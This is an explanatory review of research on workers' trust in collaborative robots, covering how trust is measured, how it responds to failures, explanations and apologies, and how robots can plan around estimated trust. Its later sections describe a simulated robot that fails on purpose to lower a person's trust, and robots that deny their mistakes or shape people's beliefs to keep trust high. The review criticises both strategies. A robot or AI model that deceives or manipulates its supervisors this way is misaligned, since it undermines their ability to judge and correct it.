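In 2015, George Charalambous, Sarah Fletcher and Philip Webb published a trust scale specifically for industrial robots. Its ten items cover how the robot moves and how fast it picks things up, whether it feels safe to work with, and how reliable the robot and its gripper seem. A firm should look at the scores for each part separately, because a worker who fears the gripper may get the same total as one who expects it to drop screws. Making the robot approach more gently might reassure the first worker, but the second needs a better gripper.

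When people are asked about their trust matters as much as how the question is worded. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) found that researchers had almost always asked once, after the interaction. An assembler who lost confidence in the arm at ten o'clock and regained it by noon might give the same answer as one whose confidence never changed. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021) avoided this problem by asking a single question about overall trust after each of five tasks. One question is quick to answer, but it can't show what the person trusts the robot to do.

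Questionnaires also depend on honest answers. Workers may hesitate to call a robot unreliable if their manager has just spent the year's equipment budget on it, while volunteers in a laboratory lose nothing by saying so.

### Watching people

Researchers can observe behaviour without interrupting the work, but behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tracked people's movements while a robot arm helped them mix chemicals. They estimated how much attention each person paid to the gripper from the direction of the person's head. They also measured how far the head moved from its starting position, how quickly the person responded to the robot, and how closely the speed of the person's hand matched that of the robot arm.

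Gaze is an ambiguous sign of trust, since someone who stares at the robot's gripper may be worried or may just be waiting for a bracket. The distance people keep from the robot is no easier to interpret. Campagna and colleagues cite some studies in which uneasy people moved around more and others in which they froze until the robot had finished.

The researchers used machine learning to find how the signals related to trust. Participants compared pairs of robot movements that differed in duration, distance from the body and height, and chose the one that made them trust the robot more. The model predicted these choices with 84% accuracy from the person's behaviour and the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path. This could help an integrator choose between two movements, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't measure the absolute level of trust. Someone who prefers one movement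 may distrust both.

Takeovers measure reliance directly, which is closer to what a firm needs to know. Hancock and colleagues cite evidence that people step in sooner when they trust a robot less. But workload also affects reliance. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, cite research in which people under a heavy mental load kept relying on a robot even though they trusted it less. If takeovers at the gearbox bench fall by half in a month, the robot may have improved, or the supervisor may now have more robot arms to watch.

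Physiological signals, such as heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, can pick up reactions that people don't notice or don't report. Naderi and colleagues warn that these signals are difficult to interpret as measures of trust. A fast heartbeat could come from fear or from lifting a gearbox housing.

Different measures of the same thing can also give different results. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, asked 24 people to steer a robot arm remotely while tapping a rhythm. People reported a lower mental load in rounds where the robot did more of the steering, but neither their pupils nor their tapping showed a clear effect. These were measures of workload, but there is little reason to expect measures of trust to agree any better.

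### Comparing trust with the robot's record

Even a perfect measure of trust could not show whether the trust is justified. Suppose the arm hands over steel brackets correctly 99 times in 100 and the new aluminium ones 70 times in 100. The assembler predicts how many of the next 100 handovers it will get right, once before her first shift with both kinds of bracket and again two weeks later.

| | Actual successes | First prediction | Prediction after two weeks |
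|---|---|---|---|
| Steel brackets | 99 | 95 | 97 |
| Aluminium brackets | 70 | 95 | 75 |
| Average prediction | | 95 | 86 |
| Average error | | 14.5 | 3.5 |

The worker's trust has become much better calibrated, and she has learned which brackets to check. A manager who saw only the average prediction would conclude that her trust was falling and might try to restore it, which would undo what she has learned.

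The firm can compare behaviour with the record in the same way, by noting whether each check or takeover was needed. Takeovers are harder to judge than checks, because once the worker has taken the bracket from the gripper, nobody knows whether the arm would have dropped it. Where a drop would do no harm, the firm can sometimes let the arm continue and see whether it drops the bracket.

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues called for comparisons between people's perceptions of robots and the robots' actual capabilities. In many experiments since then, researchers have still treated a higher trust score as a good result in itself.

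### What moves trust

Hancock and colleagues combined the results of 10 correlational studies of trust and 11 experiments. They sorted the influences on trust into those related to the robot, the person and the environment, which includes the task and the team. They divided the robot's influences into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, human likeness and how close it comes to the person.

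A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. The experimental effect, d, is the difference between two groups' average trust, divided by the standard deviation. If trust follows a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means about 76% of people in the higher-trust group score above the other group's average.

| Influence on trust | Correlation r | Experimental effect d |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
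| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |
| Person | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |

The correlations are good evidence that performance matters more than appearance or manner. The experiments are weaker evidence, because the performance figure comes from only two of them. The size of an experimental effect also depends on how large a difference the researchers created. A robot that fails half the time will lower trust more than one that fails once in a hundred attempts, and it is unclear what difference in friendliness would be a fair comparison with either.

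The figure for personal traits is even less reliable. It is given as an average of −0.02, but the two studies behind it had effects of +0.01 and −0.88. The first would have to count for nearly thirty times as much as the second to produce that average, so there may be a misprint. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that people's traits don't matter. When Hancock and others updated the analysis in 2021, in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, they found significant influences in all three categories, including the person.

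A robot's manner can raise trust without improving the work. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot. One version offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration or hesitation, while the other mostly waited for questions. People trusted the responsive version more, but there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. This was a pilot study, and because some people dropped out, assignment to the two versions was not fully random.

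### From first contact to the first failure

People often start with a fair amount of trust in a robot they have never used. In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) showed 39 people a picture of a cobot and asked how much they trusted it. Their average rating was 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly above the midpoint. They could judge the cobot only by its appearance and what they had heard about such machines.

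Alhaji and colleagues tracked trust from the first task onwards. Their 32 participants wore a headset that displayed a virtual cobot in a real room, and worked with it to take apart electric car batteries. The person placed a battery within reach and named a screw, and the robot loosened it. Each battery had four screws. The first battery had no rusty screws, and each battery after that had one more, up to all four on the fifth. In one run, the robot loosened every screw. In the other, it failed on the rusty ones, and on the last battery it struck the casing and caused a virtual explosion. Half the participants had the reliable run first.

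On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the reliable robot rose from 5.2 after the first battery to 6.0 after the fifth. Trust in the unreliable robot fell from 5.9 to 2.7. The researchers estimate that trust fell about twice as steeply as it rose, even without the explosion. They take this as evidence that trust is hard to build and easy to lose.

That may be true, but the experiment exaggerates the contrast. Trust began so high that it could rise by less than two points but fall by more than four. The participants also knew that the robot could handle normal screws, so they had reason to adjust their trust more after an unexpected failure than after an expected success. A comparable test of gaining trust would begin with people who expected the robot to fail.

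Glawe and colleagues found a similar drop in a virtual warehouse, where a cobot fetched packages from a high shelf. Trust averaged 4.0 out of 6 after tasks in which the cobot worked and 2.7 after failures. In the mild failure the gripper didn't work, and in the severe one the cobot knocked over a shelf. The severe failure reduced trust more, even though participants had to climb the stairs and fetch the package themselves after both. Participants may have been thinking about what else the arm could hit.

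The cobot failed in four of six tasks over the session, and general trust fell from 3.9 to 3.0. There seems to be little reason to prevent that drop, since the trust of a person who still trusted the cobot as much as before would be poorly calibrated.

### Explanations and warnings

Unexpected behaviour can reduce trust even when nothing has gone wrong. Kox and colleagues tested this with 82 people, mostly students, in a virtual military mission. Each followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, but in the mission it turned off before the river came into view. It did so silently for half the participants, while for the other half a voice explained that the river had dried up and a faster route was available.

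Right after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated their trust in the robot 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who hadn't. Their trust had stayed about the same, while the others' had dropped. The messages didn't increase participants' reported workload or make them worse at counting barrels along the way. Routine updates during training, when the robot did as expected, had no effect on trust.

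The team then either arrived early or ran into quicksand in the riverbed, which hadn't dried out completely, and failed the mission. Trust ended 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. The explanation still helped, but it did not make failure any less damaging to trust.

The quicksand part is the most revealing about calibration, because the same explanation kept trust steady in both groups even though it turned out to be wrong for one of them. People had no way to check the explanation when they heard it. An explanation can therefore maintain trust in a bad decision as well as a good one, unless it includes something the listener can verify. At the gearbox bench, "part not recognised" shown beside a camera image would be more useful than a fluent sentence with no image.

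Alhaji and colleagues tested warnings before the action. In a second phase, the virtual cobot announced "I can" or "I cannot" before each rusty screw, and the announcement was true in one run and false in another. Sixteen people worked with the reliable robot and sixteen with the unreliable one. Their average trust was:

| | No announcement | True announcement | False announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
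| Robot that loosened every screw | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Robot that failed on rusty screws | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

True announcements made no significant difference to trust in the reliable robot, but they raised trust in the unreliable one by 1.6 points, even though it still failed on every rusty screw. People seem to have given it credit for warning them of its failures. That is sensible if they came to trust its warnings more and its screwdriving no more than before, but a single question about overall trust can't show whether they did.

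Some of the increase may also come from familiarity, because the announcements always came in the second phase, after everyone had seen the robot fail. Trust rose by 0.9 points even when the announcements were false, though this rise was not statistically significant. The difference between true and false announcements was only 0.7 points.

The researchers suggest that deliberately false warnings could reduce trust when it is too high. This seems a bad idea for a workplace, because an assembler who discovers that some warnings are false has good reason to ignore the true ones.

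The experiment is also limited as a test of reliance. Participants had to approve the action even after hearing "I cannot", so we don't know how many would have loosened the screw themselves. Alhaji and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Desai and others in which people could choose when to take control of a remotely operated robot. When the robot displayed its confidence in its sensors, people made better decisions about when to take over, but their trust scores did not change. Those better decisions are what matter to a firm, and a questionnaire alone would not have detected them.

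### Apologies, promises and better performance

After a failure, a robot can apologise, explain what happened or promise to do better. Naderi and colleagues tested an apology with 30 people and a real four-legged robot in two tasks based on construction work, delivering bricks and counting them. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust recovered by 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

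Most of the recovery came from the items about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only in part. This is roughly how well-calibrated people should respond, because an apology shows only that the robot can report a failure, and it may still be unable to carry bricks. However, the total score on Schaefer's scale combines both sets of ratings, so a firm that saw only the total might think the apology had restored confidence in the robot's work.

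Information alone had a smaller effect on trust in the warehouse experiment. After some failures, participants saw a message on a screen about the failure and their safety. Their trust was on average about 0.3 points higher than after the same failures without the message, which is roughly a fifth of the drop in trust that the failures caused. Glawe and colleagues point out that some participants may not have read the message.

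In the Delft master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) compared people's trust in a robot and in a human teammate. Participants built figures from blocks, following instructions from one or the other. The instructions were wrong in the second round, and the robot or human then apologised, explained and promised to do better. Participants trusted the robot less at first, but their trust in the human fell more after the mistake. Trust in the robot then returned to its starting level, and trust in the human almost did. Even then, participants were less willing to rely on the robot than on the human. The figure in the last round was also correct, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the apology, explanation and promise.

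In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had a robot co-worker make several mistakes and respond with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses ever fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness. Denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well.

Good performance may repair trust better than any of these. Half the participants in the battery experiment met the unreliable robot first, and their trust had fallen to 2.3 by the time of the explosion. They then worked through five batteries with the reliable version, which gave no apology or explanation. Their trust still ended at 5.9, close to the 6.1 of people who had never seen the robot fail. They may have seen the second run as a fresh start or thought the robot had been repaired, which would be a good reason to trust it again. A firm that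 has fixed a fault could similarly show the assembler a series of successful handovers of the part the robot used to mishandle.

### The missing factory workers

Very few field studies follow factory workers' trust in a cobot for weeks or months. Most of the evidence comes from single laboratory sessions with young, educated people. The sessions took about an hour in the battery and remote-steering experiments, and about half an hour in the experiment with the talking robot. The participants in the battery experiment were university students and employees, none of whom had worked with a robot arm. Only three of the 39 people in the virtual warehouse worked in production.

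In an hour-long session with students, researchers control what the robot does and who sees it, so they can show that a failure lowers trust or that an explanation softens the effect of a surprise, at least for the first few encounters. They can't show what happens to trust after hundreds of parts in a day, or whether a bad first week still matters in the third month. The session also leaves out colleagues who call the robot useless, daily quotas and the fear of losing a job to the machine.

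The risk of injury is largely missing too. Most participants in the battery experiment felt safe, since the arm was virtual and couldn't hit them. How safe they felt was strongly related to their trust at only one of the five measurements in the reliable run. This doesn't show that safety matters little to someone standing beside a real, moving 20 kg robot.

Research in factories gives a fuller picture but mostly relies on interviews and surveys, which can't trace trust from day to day. For *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (2015), Allison Sauppé and Bilge Mutlu observed and interviewed people at three manufacturing sites that used the two-armed robot Baxter. Workers relied on cues from the robot to understand what it was doing and to feel safe near it. Glawe and colleagues also describe a survey of 530 blue-collar workers by Kaur and others. Workers felt most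 autonomous with cobots that helped only when needed, and least autonomous with those that helped always or never. The survey measured workers' sense of control over their own work, which is related to trust but distinct from it.

### Does supervising a robot build trust?

Firms often introduce a robot under close supervision, hoping that people will come to trust it. The experiments test this only indirectly, because they didn't compare supervised with unsupervised work. But they suggest that some parts of supervision help more than others.

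Predictability has the best support. In the battery experiment, people who found the reliable robot more predictable also trusted it more, from the first battery to the last. This is a correlation, and trust could make a robot seem predictable, but the explanation in the military mission also suggests that predictability increases trust. Supervision gives people time to learn what the arm normally does. The night-shift assembler who mistook a protective stop for a malfunction might have kept using the arm if someone had shown him the stop on his first evening and explained what triggers it.

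The evidence on control is less clear. Pan and colleagues found that the robot's share of the steering affected trust, but control was not the only thing that changed. The arm's commanded position was a weighted average of the robot's command and the person's:

u = γ·u_r + (1 − γ)·u_h

Here u_r is the robot's command, u_h is the person's, and γ is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. The robot's command always followed the correct path exactly, so the error in the combined command was (1 − γ) times the person's own error. At γ = 0.8, only a fifth of the person's error remained. People with less control therefore had a more accurate arm, and the experiment can't separate the effect of control from the effect of accuracy. To find out whether a stop button builds trust, researchers would have to give it to some people and not others while the robot performed equally well for both groups.

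People trust a robot less after seeing it fail, and those who supervise it in the early weeks, when it is likely to fail most, will see many failures. Seeing them is useful if people learn which situations cause trouble, but harmful if they keep judging the robot by its first week after it has improved, or if they take over so early that they never see it succeed. A supervisor who grabs every aluminium bracket out of caution won't see whether the new camera has helped, and so will have no reason to stop.

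A supervisor's trust in a robot can also depend on which part of its work they see. Suppose an arm completes 980 of 1,000 handovers alone and needs help with the other 20. The assembler at the bench sees all 1,000 and can form a fair opinion. A supervisor who comes only when called sees the 20 problems and none of the successes, so they could easily trust the arm less than its record justifies. Showing the supervisor a random sample of ordinary handovers, and asking them to predict each result beforehand, would correct that impression and also measure how well they know the robot.

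## Letting the robot act on an estimate of trust

If a robot could estimate how much its supervisor trusts it, it could adapt to someone who takes every aluminium bracket herself. It could start with the steel brackets, or ask her to take the difficult ones before she felt she had to step in. It would need a way to estimate her trust without repeatedly questioning her, and a rule for acting on the estimate. Researchers have developed both, mostly for laboratory tasks with a few objects.

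### Keeping score of successes and failures

The simplest estimate uses only what the person has seen the robot do. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, calculate trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, from two running totals:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, usually larger, to β. The starting totals represent the trust a person brings to the robot, and larger ones make it slower to change. (Formally, α and β define a beta distribution, a spread of probabilities between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.)

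Suppose both totals start at 10, a success is worth 1 and a failure 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| After ten successes | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| After one failure | 20 | 13 | 0.61 |
| After six more successes | 26 | 13 | 0.67 |

The robot needs six successes to make up for one failure. A failure on the first attempt would cut trust by 0.065, but one after 200 straight successes would cut it by only 0.013.

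Trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the robot's reliability. With these weights, that level is 0.75 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. This isn't necessarily undertrust, because the scale measures an attitude, not a predicted success rate.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. When the model was given a person's first ten trust ratings and one more every ten trials, its typical error was 0.072. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error grew to 0.085. So the robot still has to ask people about their trust occasionally, but far less often than an experimenter would.

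The model assumes that the robot's ability never changes, so its estimate of trust lags when the robot improves. Suppose the arm fails at 20 of its first 40 aluminium handovers, which brings trust down to 0.30, and the firm then fixes the camera. The formula requires 40 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.50 and 600 to bring it to 0.90. But participants in the battery experiment regained their trust within five batteries of starting work with the reliable version. Unless the firm reset the totals after a repair, a robot that relied on the formula would keep underestimating its supervisor's trust long after she had regained it.

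### Inferring trust from takeovers

Two people can react differently to the same robot, so it helps to look at what they do. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, estimates a supervisor's trust from the robot's performance and the supervisor's takeovers. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tested it on recordings of 21 people supervising a simulated drone. The drone followed roads, coastlines and forest paths by camera, and the supervisor could steer it whenever it strayed.

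OPTIMo divides time into short windows, typically three seconds long, and keeps a probability for each possible level of trust. In each window, it first shifts the probabilities towards higher or lower trust according to how well the drone is doing. It then adjusts them to account for the supervisor's behaviour. If the supervisor takes over, high levels of trust become less likely, unless there was another reason for taking over, such as an instruction to follow a different road. Supervisors could also press a button to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and they rated their trust after each one-minute session.

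In Xu's fitted model of one supervisor, trust rose by 0.0064 per window while the drone did well, fell by 0.0118 in the window when the drone first failed, and fell by 0.0089 in each further window of failure. The fitted values imply that this person would almost certainly take over if trust held steady at 0.80, but almost never if it held steady at 0.87. Xu fitted a separate model to each person because someone else might leave the drone alone at 0.80. In sessions held back for testing, this supervisor's model was right about takeovers in 72% of windows.

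Takeovers are still an imperfect guide to trust. When participants repeated the same flights, they took over about as often as before, but their trust ratings changed significantly. Xu later built robots that behave more conservatively when estimated trust falls, and reports that this made teams more efficient in simulations and field trials.

### Planning around a person's trust

A robot that waits for trust to fall has already lost some of it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot plan ahead instead. Their robot arm clears a table of three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scores points for each object:

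| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stepping in is always safe but scores nothing, because the robot has saved the person no work.

The researchers describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects remain but not the person's trust, which the model represents on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each trust level and updates these probabilities after every object, based on whether the person stepped in and whether the robot succeeded. It follows the plan with the highest expected total score, counting later points very slightly less than earlier ones.

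To plan this way, the robot has to predict how a person's trust changes and how that trust affects the person's behaviour. Chen and colleagues learned both from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, decided each time whether to step in, and reported their trust after every object. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or slipped slightly when the person stepped in.

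In the behaviour model, people with more trust expect a higher chance of success, b. The probability that they let the robot continue is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

For a person who expects the same chance of success with every object, this gives:

| Expected chance of success | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
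| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust makes little difference with a bottle but a very large difference with the glass, so the robot's plan was to build trust on the bottles and leave the glass until last. The data support this model only modestly, however. Including trust improved the fit slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4, against −156.4 without it), and people varied widely.

The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored trust and started with the most valuable objects. They tested the two versions with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real arm and could stop it with a button. Each person saw only one version, and the robot never failed.

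The robot that planned around trust scored significantly more points in both experiments. In the online experiment, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than they did with the other robot. With the real arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Average trust rose about equally with both robots, so the advantage came from building trust before reaching for the glass.

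This is good evidence that the order of work matters, but weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate trust. The researchers didn't test a fixed rule of starting with the cheapest object, which might have done just as well. At the gearbox bench, an integrator could put the steel brackets first without any model.

### When more trust makes things worse

Since the robot in these experiments never failed, nobody could trust it too much. Chen and colleagues then changed the model so that the robot would fail with the glass nine times in ten. If the person lets it continue, the expected score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8, compared with 0 if they step in. Each rise of ten percentage points in the chance that the person lets it continue therefore lowers the team's expected score by 0.78 points.

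The best plan was now to reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was likely to stop the robot. The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3, so that failing with one lost little reward. In the new plan, the robot starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot soon moves on to the glass. If the person sits still, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower trust, so that the person will probably stop it when it reaches for the glass.

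The researchers compared this plan, which maximised performance, with one that maximised trust. The trust plan also starts with the glass, because a person who steps in never sees the robot fail. But someone who trusts the robot from the start won't step in, and the glass will probably break. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the performance plan scored an average of −1.33 and the trust plan −1.67.

The difference is small and appears only in simulation, because Chen and colleagues never tested deliberate failure on people. But the reasoning behind it is sound, because the team's score depends on the person stepping in when the robot is about to fail, and a robot that maximises trust gives no weight to that.

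### Asking for help

The simulated arm couldn't ask someone else to lift a wine glass, but the simulated mobile robot in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) could ask its supervisor for help collecting objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when its path was clear and 75% of the time when something was in the way. The robot and its supervisor scored 3 points as a team if the robot succeeded, lost 4 if it failed, and scored 1 if it asked the supervisor to steer its arm. They scored nothing if the supervisor interrupted without being asked.

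The researchers fitted a model with two hidden levels of trust, high and low, to data from 33 people. In easy trials, people nearly always let the robot continue. In hard ones, they did so 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low.

These numbers determine when the robot should ask for help. In a hard trial, an attempt that nobody interrupts is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. With interruptions included, the average falls to about 1.18 points with a trusting supervisor and 0.54 with a distrustful one, while asking is always worth 1 point. The two options are equal when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. The full calculation, which also includes each action's effect on later trust, gave the same threshold. The robot therefore asks for help in hard trials when the probability is below that threshold, and never asks in easy ones.

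In a test with 18 other people, this policy had a median score of 84, against 69 for a robot that never asked. The gap probably overstates the policy's benefit. Under the fitted model, even a robot whose supervisor always trusted it would average only about 79 points, so luck may have played a part. The researchers also didn't compare the policy with asking in every hard trial, which is the obvious rule to use without a trust model.

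People also reported more trust after working with the robot that asked for help. According to the model, asking for help in a hard trial may restore lost trust, perhaps because it makes the robot seem careful. But the estimated chance of this is 13%, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so the effect might not exist.

Most supervisors have other work to do. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's (2024) *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, participants supervised the same kind of robot while keeping a mouse cursor inside a moving ball. They interrupted the robot in 9.5% of cases, compared with 17.3% in the earlier experiment, where supervising was the only task. In hard trials, a one-point change in how absorbed people were in the second task affected their reliance on the robot about twice as much as a one-point change in trust. A robot that estimated trust from takeovers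 alone would therefore overestimate it when supervisors were busy.

The researchers therefore had the robot estimate both. It asked for help in hard trials when the person's performance on the second task was poor, and otherwise when trust was low. Its median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and people interrupted it 16 times instead of 23. Only five people took part, so the test shows little more than that the method can work. A robot can also ask for help because it is unsure of its next move, which requires it to estimate its own ability but not the supervisor's trust.

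### Changing who is in control

When the robot asks for help, it hands over a single object. With *adjustable autonomy*, the robot's level of autonomy can change at any time during a task. Adjustable autonomy is *human-initiative* if only the person can change the level, and *mixed-initiative* if the robot can change it too.

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which twenty people moved a wheeled robot through a building in a simulated search for a disaster victim. They could steer the robot themselves or click on a destination and let it find its own way. Half of them decided alone when to switch between the two. For the other half, the robot could also switch if it was moving towards its goal much more slowly than a navigation program expected. At times, the researchers made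 both kinds of control harder by distracting the person with puzzles and adding noise to the robot's laser scanner.

Over five trials, trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 with mixed initiative and from 4.35 to 4.55 with human initiative. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups was not, so this doesn't show that mixed initiative builds more trust. Understanding seems to have mattered more, since people in the mixed-initiative group who felt that they and the robot understood each other switched less often and finished sooner.

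The robot in this experiment switched according to how well the task was going. Chiou and colleagues leave switching based on trust for later work, and performance may well be the better guide, since a supervisor's distrust can be mistaken, while something clearly has to change when a robot stops making progress. An unexpected switch can itself be a hazard, so the robot's switches came with an alarm, a spoken announcement and a message on the screen.

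A cobot can also adjust who plans the work. In *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024) had 48 people share pick-and-place tasks with a cobot. The person and the robot could each choose tasks or assign them to the other. The robot estimated whether the person preferred to lead or follow and went along with that preference unless it took the team too far from an efficient plan. If the person performed badly, the robot took the lead again. The researchers conclude that the method improved both the team's performance and people's view of the robot. Its advantage is that it treats preference and performance separately, so the robot can detect poor performance even when the person strongly prefers to lead.

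### One number for everyone

A model that predicts trust well on average can still be wrong about a particular worker. Guo and Yang found three kinds of people in their data. Most adjusted their trust to the drones' performance much as the formula predicted. Others' trust swung up and down, and four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout. A robot would waste time trying to win over one of those four with a run of easy successes.

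Fitting the model to each person, as Xu did, deals with part of this, but it requires some data from everyone. That is reasonable for an assembler who works with the same arm for a year, but not for a temporary worker there for an afternoon. For newcomers, the robot has to start with the average and correct it as it goes.

Fitting the estimate to each person doesn't help if trust is more than one number. Xie, Bodala and colleagues, in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people whether they would let a drone act alone in searching, mapping and firefighting. Overall trust wasn't enough to predict their decisions. People also considered whether the drone was capable of the new task and whether it would aim for the right thing, such as a safe target instead of a risky one with a higher reward. Those told another person was flying the drone reported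 more trust than those told it was a robot, but didn't consistently hand over more of the work.

At the gearbox bench, a single estimate of trust would average the assembler's confidence in the robot with steel parts and her doubts about it with aluminium ones. Keeping separate totals for each part would be an easy improvement, although the robot would need more data.

### Managing trust honestly

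Deliberate failure is a form of deception. But one could argue that it gives the person a truer idea of what will happen to the glass, and that a dropped bottle is better than a broken glass. Chen and colleagues add that a warning may not be enough. For example, drivers may ignore Tesla's instruction to keep their hands on the wheel once its Autopilot has worked well for thousands of miles.

But the robot can lift bottles. If it pretends it can't in order to lower the person's trust in how it handles glasses, the person may trust it less with bottles too and start stepping in for those. The model also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. An assembler who discovered the trick would have reason to doubt every later failure, and perhaps the successes too. Faking a failure could also be dangerous, since people tend to grab at falling parts. The robot could teach the same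 lesson honestly by trying to lift an unbreakable glass and failing.

Inflated trust is a more likely problem, because a firm has more to gain from it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates that when a delivery robot fails, denial is the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust, while a long explanation works best once trust is low. Esterwood and Robert found that denials were the least effective response, so the result may depend on the task. But where denial works, a firm that rewards a robot for high trust will teach it to deny its mistakes.

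A robot can have such influence without a hidden operator, as did the talking robot that Heron and Lau tested, which gained trust without reliably improving people's answers. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) goes further by having the robot try to shape a person's beliefs over repeated encounters. Participants used a steering wheel to drive through 20 simulated merges with each of three versions of a robot car. They rated their comfort, their trust, and whether they could anticipate what the car would do next. The question about anticipation is especially useful because researchers can compare a person's predictions with what the car does.

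The usual reply is to reward the robot for the team's results instead of for trust. This works in the wine-glass simulation, where the robot lowers trust that is too high, but only because the robot has an accurate estimate of how often it will fail. If it estimated a 95% chance of success with the glass when the real figure was 50%, it would calculate an expected gain of 2.4 points from each attempt the person allowed. It would therefore build up trust, and the team would lose an average of 3 points per attempt. The firm therefore has to measure the robot's reliability before letting it influence anyone. The firm should also limit the robot to honest methods, such as choosing the order of work, showing its record and asking for help. Workers should be told that the robot adapts to their takeovers.

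### Keeping trust out of the safety limits

An estimate of trust doesn't measure whether the robot is safe. The day-shift assembler trusts the arm and the night-shift assembler doesn't, but at the same speed it would hit either person's hand equally hard. If the arm moved faster around people who trusted it, it would move fastest beside the assembler who trusts it enough to have stopped watching it.

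The robot that asked distrustful supervisors for help has the same weakness. With a trusting supervisor, it attempted every hard pick, although one in four failed and a failure could mean a collision with the shelf. Its chance of failing didn't depend on the supervisor's trust. Taking that risk may be acceptable in a simulation, where a failure loses four points, but not where the robot could hit someone's hand.

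The robot can safely use an estimate of trust to choose which bracket comes first, how much to explain and when to ask for help. The limits on speed, force and distance have to come from the integrator's measurements, and the safety functions have to enforce them whatever the estimate is.

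## Turning human corrections into robot skill

When the gearbox arm asks for help with an aluminium bracket, a human correction gets the assembler her bracket, but the arm will need the same help next time unless somebody changes its policy. The correction can be used to change the policy because it pairs a situation the policy handled badly with an example of how to handle it well.

### From a takeover to a new policy

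The loop starts with the policy in control. Suppose a reflection in the camera image causes the gripper to drift 2 cm to the left of an aluminium bracket. The supervisor takes hold of the arm, guides the gripper onto the bracket and lets go. Throughout, the controller records the camera images, the arm's movements and whether the policy or the supervisor is in control.

Engineers then label the recording, marking which movements came from the person, which led to the mistake, and whether the handover succeeded. They retrain the policy on the old and new data together, test it and release it to the arm. Then the firm counts interventions again. If the new policy handles reflections better, there should be fewer, and engineers use those that remain for the next round of retraining.

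A retrained arm may take a path that nobody saw when the integrator validated the installation, so retraining must not be able to change the safety functions.

### Why copying demonstrations isn't enough

The assembler could instead guide the arm through 500 perfect handovers and have the policy learn to copy them. Researchers call this *behavioural cloning*. Its weakness is that a policy's mistakes change the situations it has to handle next. If the gripper drifts 2 cm off, the policy has no example of how to get back, because that never happens in a perfect demonstration. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the arm even further from anything in the demonstrations.

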